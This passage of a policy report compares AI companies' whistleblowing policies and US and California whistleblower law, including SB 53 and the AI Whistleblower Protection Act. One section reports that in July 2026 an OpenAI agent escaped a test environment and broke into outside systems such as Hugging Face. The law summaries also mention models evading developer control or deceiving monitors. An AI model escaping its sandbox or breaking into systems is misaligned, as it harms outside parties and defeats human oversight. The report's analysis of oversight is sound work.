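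OpenAI states that it cannot access metadata that would identify someone who uses the Integrity Line anonymously. This is a stronger assurance than a promise not to look at such metadata, but the policy gives employees no way to check the claim. The 2024 version of the policy also prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. In the main text of the 2026 version, OpenAI omits that prohibition and promises to respect requests for anonymity.

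Anthropic did not publish a comparable policy until December 2025, five months after the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) began a campaign for companies to release their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the document partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It therefore doesn't cover an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release even though that policy permits it. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its unpublished internal rules also covered safety concerns that involve no breach of a specific policy.

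Under the 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic staff can choose who receives a report about a breach. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and an executive who does not work under that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate, which makes it harder for managers to suppress a complaint than at OpenAI.

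An Anthropic employee said in the 2024 LessWrong discussion that the reporting form ran on an outside company's platform. People could reach it from a personal device, even after leaving Anthropic, and log back in with a random password to exchange messages. Reporters therefore rely less on Anthropic's word, although they still have to trust the platform. The employee conceded that little could be done when only one person could have written a report.

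Anthropic can choose whether to tell the public about a serious breach that it has confirmed. It also plans to give outside reviewers nearly complete versions of its risk reports and let them publish criticism. These reviewers resemble the independent organisation in the letter's second demand, but they get their information from the company, not its employees. Anthropic also shares the unredacted reports with at least 200 staff, so if one of them complained that the public version hid something important, many people could be the source.

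Google DeepMind is the hardest of the three to assess because the public can't read its internal policies. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had a public policy, and pointed to Google's Code of Conduct and several internal policies. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) did not accept the code as a public whistleblowing policy, though the code does list reporting channels and forbid retaliation. In the survey, Google DeepMind said that it used technical measures to protect anonymous reporters and that its investigators could examine senior managers without asking permission. It also described the most generous timetable of the three, with an outcome within 90 days and a right to go to regulators or other outsiders if the company misses its deadlines. If these rules work as described, a whistleblower would be better off under them than under OpenAI's.

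None of the three companies has published a process that sends an employee's anonymous report to the board, a regulator and an independent expert body together. OpenAI comes closest on regulators, because its staff may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. It promises not to retaliate against those who do so in good faith.

### What staff may tell the public

OpenAI says that it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, which sounds like the distinction in the letter's third demand, but its policy lists any "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" of confidential information as misconduct. OpenAI also asks staff in the policy to report misconduct by their colleagues. An employee who told a newspaper that managers had laughed off a safety problem could therefore be reported to the hotline, despite revealing no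 trade secret.

The policy's appendix makes an exception for the European Union, where the law sometimes protects people who go public. It applies, for instance, if an employee has already reported a concern and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if the employee reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. This resembles the letter's fourth demand. OpenAI includes it as a description of European law and offers nothing similar to its staff in California.

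In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose "Full" when asked whether their policies protect people who go to outsiders, such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies, which are only one of the groups in the question. Google DeepMind said elsewhere in the survey that its contracts limit public disclosure, which is hard to reconcile with its answer of "Full". Neither company's answer is enough to assure employees that they can safely talk to a reporter.

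### Independent ratings

The same survey probably influenced the companies' ratings. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave OpenAI 3.56 out of 10, Anthropic 2.44 and Google DeepMind 1.54. ISO 37002, the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems, scored 8.35. The institute's November *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) put all three companies between 4.7 and 4.9, with Google slightly ahead. Anthropic had still not published a policy, and Google had only its code of conduct, so much of their improvement probably came from what they told the institute.

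The scores for individual criteria are more useful than the averages. OpenAI scored 10 for making its policy accessible, while Google scored 2 and Anthropic scored 0. For the range of people the policy protects, OpenAI scored 3 and the other two scored 10. OpenAI employees could read the rules before deciding whether to speak, while the other companies claimed to protect more people under rules that outsiders could not see.

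By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had given Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-minus. Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth is company structure, and the seven reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, so the grades do not measure whistleblowing alone. One of the reviewers was Stuart Russell, who had endorsed the open letter. The index also shows that a good policy does not guarantee good practice, since Meta's policy scored reasonably well but the institute criticised the company for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

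AIWI compared OpenAI's January 2026 policy with 13 recommendations it had made on the earlier version and found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so they may not account for all the changes. AIWI called the result the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company, but found no appeals process and no clear sign that Compliance was independent of the company's lawyers and executives. It was also unclear whether the promise not to retaliate gave employees any rights they could enforce in court beyond those the law already provides.

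AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious, even internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that people who reported internally account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. Using the official channel therefore does not guarantee safety, but the figure does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous than going outside, because most people may try their employer first.

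### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In early January 2026, around the time it adopted the new policy, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT that Altman had announced the previous October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in February. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, OpenAI fired her after a leave of absence and said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false" (Newser, *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'*, 2026). TechSpot writes that the firing was reportedly unrelated to any issue she had raised.

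The order of events proves little, because product policy executives argue about launches as part of their job, and almost any dismissal of one would follow such a disagreement. But a company that wanted to remove a critic would also probably give an unrelated reason. To judge which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know when the male colleague complained, what the investigators found and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against people who had not opposed a launch. Companies rarely release such records, partly to protect the privacy of those involved.

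Beiermeister's objection might well have counted as an AI safety concern under OpenAI's policy, whose examples include insufficient safeguards against known risks. But the policy does not provide for outside review of suspected retaliation. Employees are told to report it to OpenAI, which then investigates itself.

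## Whistleblower law before and after the letter

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has protected workers one industry at a time, with federal statutes for people who report safety problems on railways or in food plants, but none written for people who work on AI. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" even when nobody has broken the law, but it applies only to government employees.

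Most states protect employees only when they report illegal acts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives New York as the exception. LawAI adds Illinois, whose statute protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger. But most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, where the main statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees only if they suspect a violation of the law. An employee fired for warning about a danger that breaks no law could still argue in court that the dismissal violated public policy, but even a lawyer would struggle to predict the result.

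Trade secret law has the same gap. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Suppose a tester finds that a model is very good at helping people make a biological weapon, and the company releases the model anyway. If no law forbids the release, the company could fire the tester for telling the government and perhaps sue over any trade secrets in the report.

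### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's agreements were easier to challenge under securities law. In 2024, lawyers for a group of current and former employees wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They argued that the agreements broke an SEC rule by making no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.

A company violates Rule 21F-17 if it imposes an agreement that impedes people from contacting the SEC, even if the agreement never silences anyone. Normally, an employee finds out whether a secrecy clause is enforceable by breaching it and waiting for a lawsuit, but this rule lets the SEC act against the company while the employee is still keeping quiet. The SEC brought a record number of such cases in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

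The rule protects contact with the SEC, whose job is to protect investors. A warning that a model could help someone make a weapon would qualify only if it also involved a securities violation, such as the company misleading investors about its safety tests.

### From the signatories to the lawmakers

William Saunders testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024 and attached the open letter to his statement. His allegations were more specific than the letter's. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This gives some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner's complaint about the company's security. Saunders asked for a clear point of contact for insiders, legal protection for whistleblowers,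 and independent testing of AI systems.

That month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a contested state bill on frontier AI. He then appointed a working group, whose draft report included a section on the importance of protecting whistleblowers. The legislature cited the group's principles with approval in SB 53, the law that followed in 2025. A floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as SB 53's sponsors.

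It is hard to tell how much the open letter itself contributed to these laws, and there is stronger evidence for the influence of restrictive exit agreements. Bullock and Arnold write that the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork helped convince lawmakers that they needed to act. Booth (2025), in *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*, presents SB 53's protections as a response to concerns raised by employees at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When Senators Chris Coons and Chuck Grassley announced their federal bill, they cited restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements and did not mention the letter (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard Saunders, later co-sponsored that bill. The testimony may have persuaded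 him, but the order of events doesn't establish that.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Some duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

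The new whistleblower rights belong to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A safety tester probably qualifies, but a product engineer who happens to see the test results might not. Contractors do not qualify, and the definition does not mention former employees, who made up most of the letter's signatories.

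These employees can report a breach of the law's transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause for their belief, not proof. But a catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of equity does not count as damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

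- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI gives the example of a model that provides extremely effective guidance on attacks with conventional explosives. Such a model might endanger hundreds of people, but conventional explosives are not on the list.

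A covered employee can take a report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or the independent expert organisation that the signatories wanted. The company may not retaliate or make a contract that prevents these reports. As with Rule 21F-17, such a contract is unlawful from the start, even if nobody breaches it.

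Companies above the revenue threshold must also run an internal process for anonymous reports, send the reporter monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except that anyone accused in a report doesn't receive it. This guarantees that the board eventually hears of a concern, while OpenAI's own policy doesn't. But the law requires only a "reasonable" process and gives employees no way to check that it hides their identity. It also sets no deadline after which the process counts as having failed, so Eve, the employee in Saunders's example, could keep receiving monthly updates indefinitely.

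In court, an employee must show that the protected report was a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge deciding whether to order temporary relief while the case continues must consider the chilling effect on other employees. The judge can also make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees.

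SB 53 also indirectly helps employees outside the safety teams. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they may not make materially false statements about it. Before SB 53, a company that skipped a test it had promised to run might not have broken any law. Now skipping the test is a violation if the promise is in the company's framework, and section 1102.5 protects any California employee who reports it. This addresses much of Jacob Hilton's worry that outsiders could not tell whether companies kept their voluntary commitments.

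*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but it set a higher casualty threshold, more than 100 people, for the disasters workers could report. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also criticized the law but credited it with a secure reporting channel, protection for internal reports and a duty to tell staff their rights.

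The best argument for a narrow law is that it meets less political opposition. LawAI thought that even the earlier draft had clearly been written to minimise controversy, and some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of it. But that draft still covered contractors, so their support does not show that dropping contractors was politically necessary.

There are no public figures yet on how many people have used the new protections. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year, starting on 1 January 2027.

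### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would apply to any employer, whether or not it builds frontier models, and would protect current and former employees and contractors.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would let people report any violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to national security or to the public's health or safety. They could also report security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, a separate category that would probably include Aschenbrenner's memo. In each case, they would need only a reasonable belief that what they report is true. Employees could go to a regulator, a law enforcement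 agency, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with the power to act.

The danger test has no casualty threshold. Ben Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, gives the example of an employee who knows that a chatbot creates emotional attachments and contributes to psychotic episodes. That harm is unlikely to be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it could well be a substantial and specific danger to public health. Highly speculative fears would probably not qualify under either standard.

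Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employee might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. The reasonable-belief standard should reduce this problem, since the employee doesn't have to be right about the company's response. But an employee deciding whether to speak still can't know in advance what response courts would consider appropriate.

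Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. Employees could not sign these rights away, and a company could not force them into arbitration, a private alternative to court, before they sought relief.

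The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored a companion bill in the House. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress treats that bill as must-pass, so the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote. In September the National Whistleblower Center was still urging Congress to pass the original bill.

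Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan took another approach in June 2026 with a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its whistleblower clause also offers reinstatement and double back pay. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes protection only for people who report "a violation of federal AI law". If that is all the clause covers, it would not protect employees who report risks that no law yet addresses, which was the gap the signatories complained about.

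### New York and the European Union

New York has its own frontier AI safety law, the RAISE Act. An AI worker there can also rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which already covers dangers even when no one has broken a rule.

The European Commission's AI Office has set up what Gitau and colleagues call the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. European law also protects some people who go public, as OpenAI describes in its own policy, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill has an equivalent protection.

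### A warning before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on 21 July and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Suppose an employee in California had seen that the test environment was weak and warned the government in June.

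Under the law in 2024, she would have needed to report a violation. Breaking into another company's computers is usually a crime, but nobody had yet broken into anything, and running a risky test might have been legal.

Under SB 53, she would probably be a covered employee if she assessed the risks of such tests, but might not be if she maintained the servers. Her warning would fit the law's categories well, since it concerned a model that might evade control and carry out a cyberattack without supervision. But she would also need reasonable cause to believe that the test created a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at a software platform could be serious yet fall far short of both thresholds. She would have a much easier case if OpenAI had skipped a precaution promised in its published framework, because she could then report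 a violation regardless of the likely damage. A colleague who maintained the servers could do the same.

Her protection would also depend on whom she told. SB 53's danger clause covers reports to the state attorney general or a federal authority. It doesn't list California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must report critical safety incidents there.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have given her a better chance. She would not have needed to predict a catastrophe, and either she or the colleague could have gone to a regulator or a member of Congress. But if OpenAI had answered an earlier internal complaint by adding another network restriction, it could have argued that it had responded appropriately. She would then have had to explain why she reasonably thought the restriction was inadequate, whereas in New York she could have relied on the danger itself.

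### What the federal bills leave out

Critics of the federal bills generally want Congress to pass them, but with changes. Their first concern is that some employees will still stay silent, because the bills would make a secrecy agreement unenforceable against a protected report but would not punish a company for asking employees to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know this. Congress could copy Rule 21F-17 and ban the agreements themselves, as SB 53 already does for the employees it covers.

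The second gap is that the bill does not cover unpaid outside testers. Frontier AI companies rely on independent researchers to find dangerous abilities in their models, and many of these researchers work under unpaid partnerships. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person doing the work, so a company could legally cut off an unpaid tester who reported a problem. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, as a warning against narrow definitions. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company.

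The third gap is equity, the source of OpenAI's power over Daniel Kokotajlo. The bills ban retaliation in broad terms that might cover a clawback or exclusion from a tender offer, but they mention neither. Gitau and colleagues think an employee could probably recover vested equity, while the law on unvested equity is unsettled. They also cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California court held that stock options are not wages, which is a problem for Lawrence Lessig's argument that California's wage laws protect vested options.

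According to self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues, engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity. If a court counted only the cash, double back pay for a year out of work would be about $480,000 to $620,000. That is roughly what the engineer would have earned in an ordinary year, so the employee would gain little from the doubling, and the award would be a negligible expense for a company that spends billions on stock compensation. Both groups of critics think a short addition to the bill naming equity would solve this.

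Gitau and colleagues also want limited protection for whistleblowers who go public when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. This proposal is close to the letter's fourth demand, and they acknowledge it would be unprecedented in the United States. It would probably be the hardest of their proposals to pass, because much of the bill's appeal to companies is that it keeps disclosures confidential.

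### Whistleblower protection and the ban on state laws

The Great American AI Act would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Its sponsors describe this as raising the best state rules to a national standard. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the act would "federalize". One safety group objected that the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

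In December 2025, before the draft appeared, a coalition of whistleblower groups wrote in support of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and against federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws. The coalition wanted federal protections added to the state ones, not traded for them.

Under the Great American AI Act, contractors and AI workers outside California would gain federal protection. But a safety tester in California could lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that broke no law, along with SB 53's ban on contracts that silence workers. General labour laws would survive, so section 1102.5 would still protect Californians who reported violations.

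On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) promised a uniform national standard for transparency, audits and incident reporting, but did not mention whistleblowers. By early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on the bill beyond its referral to two House committees.
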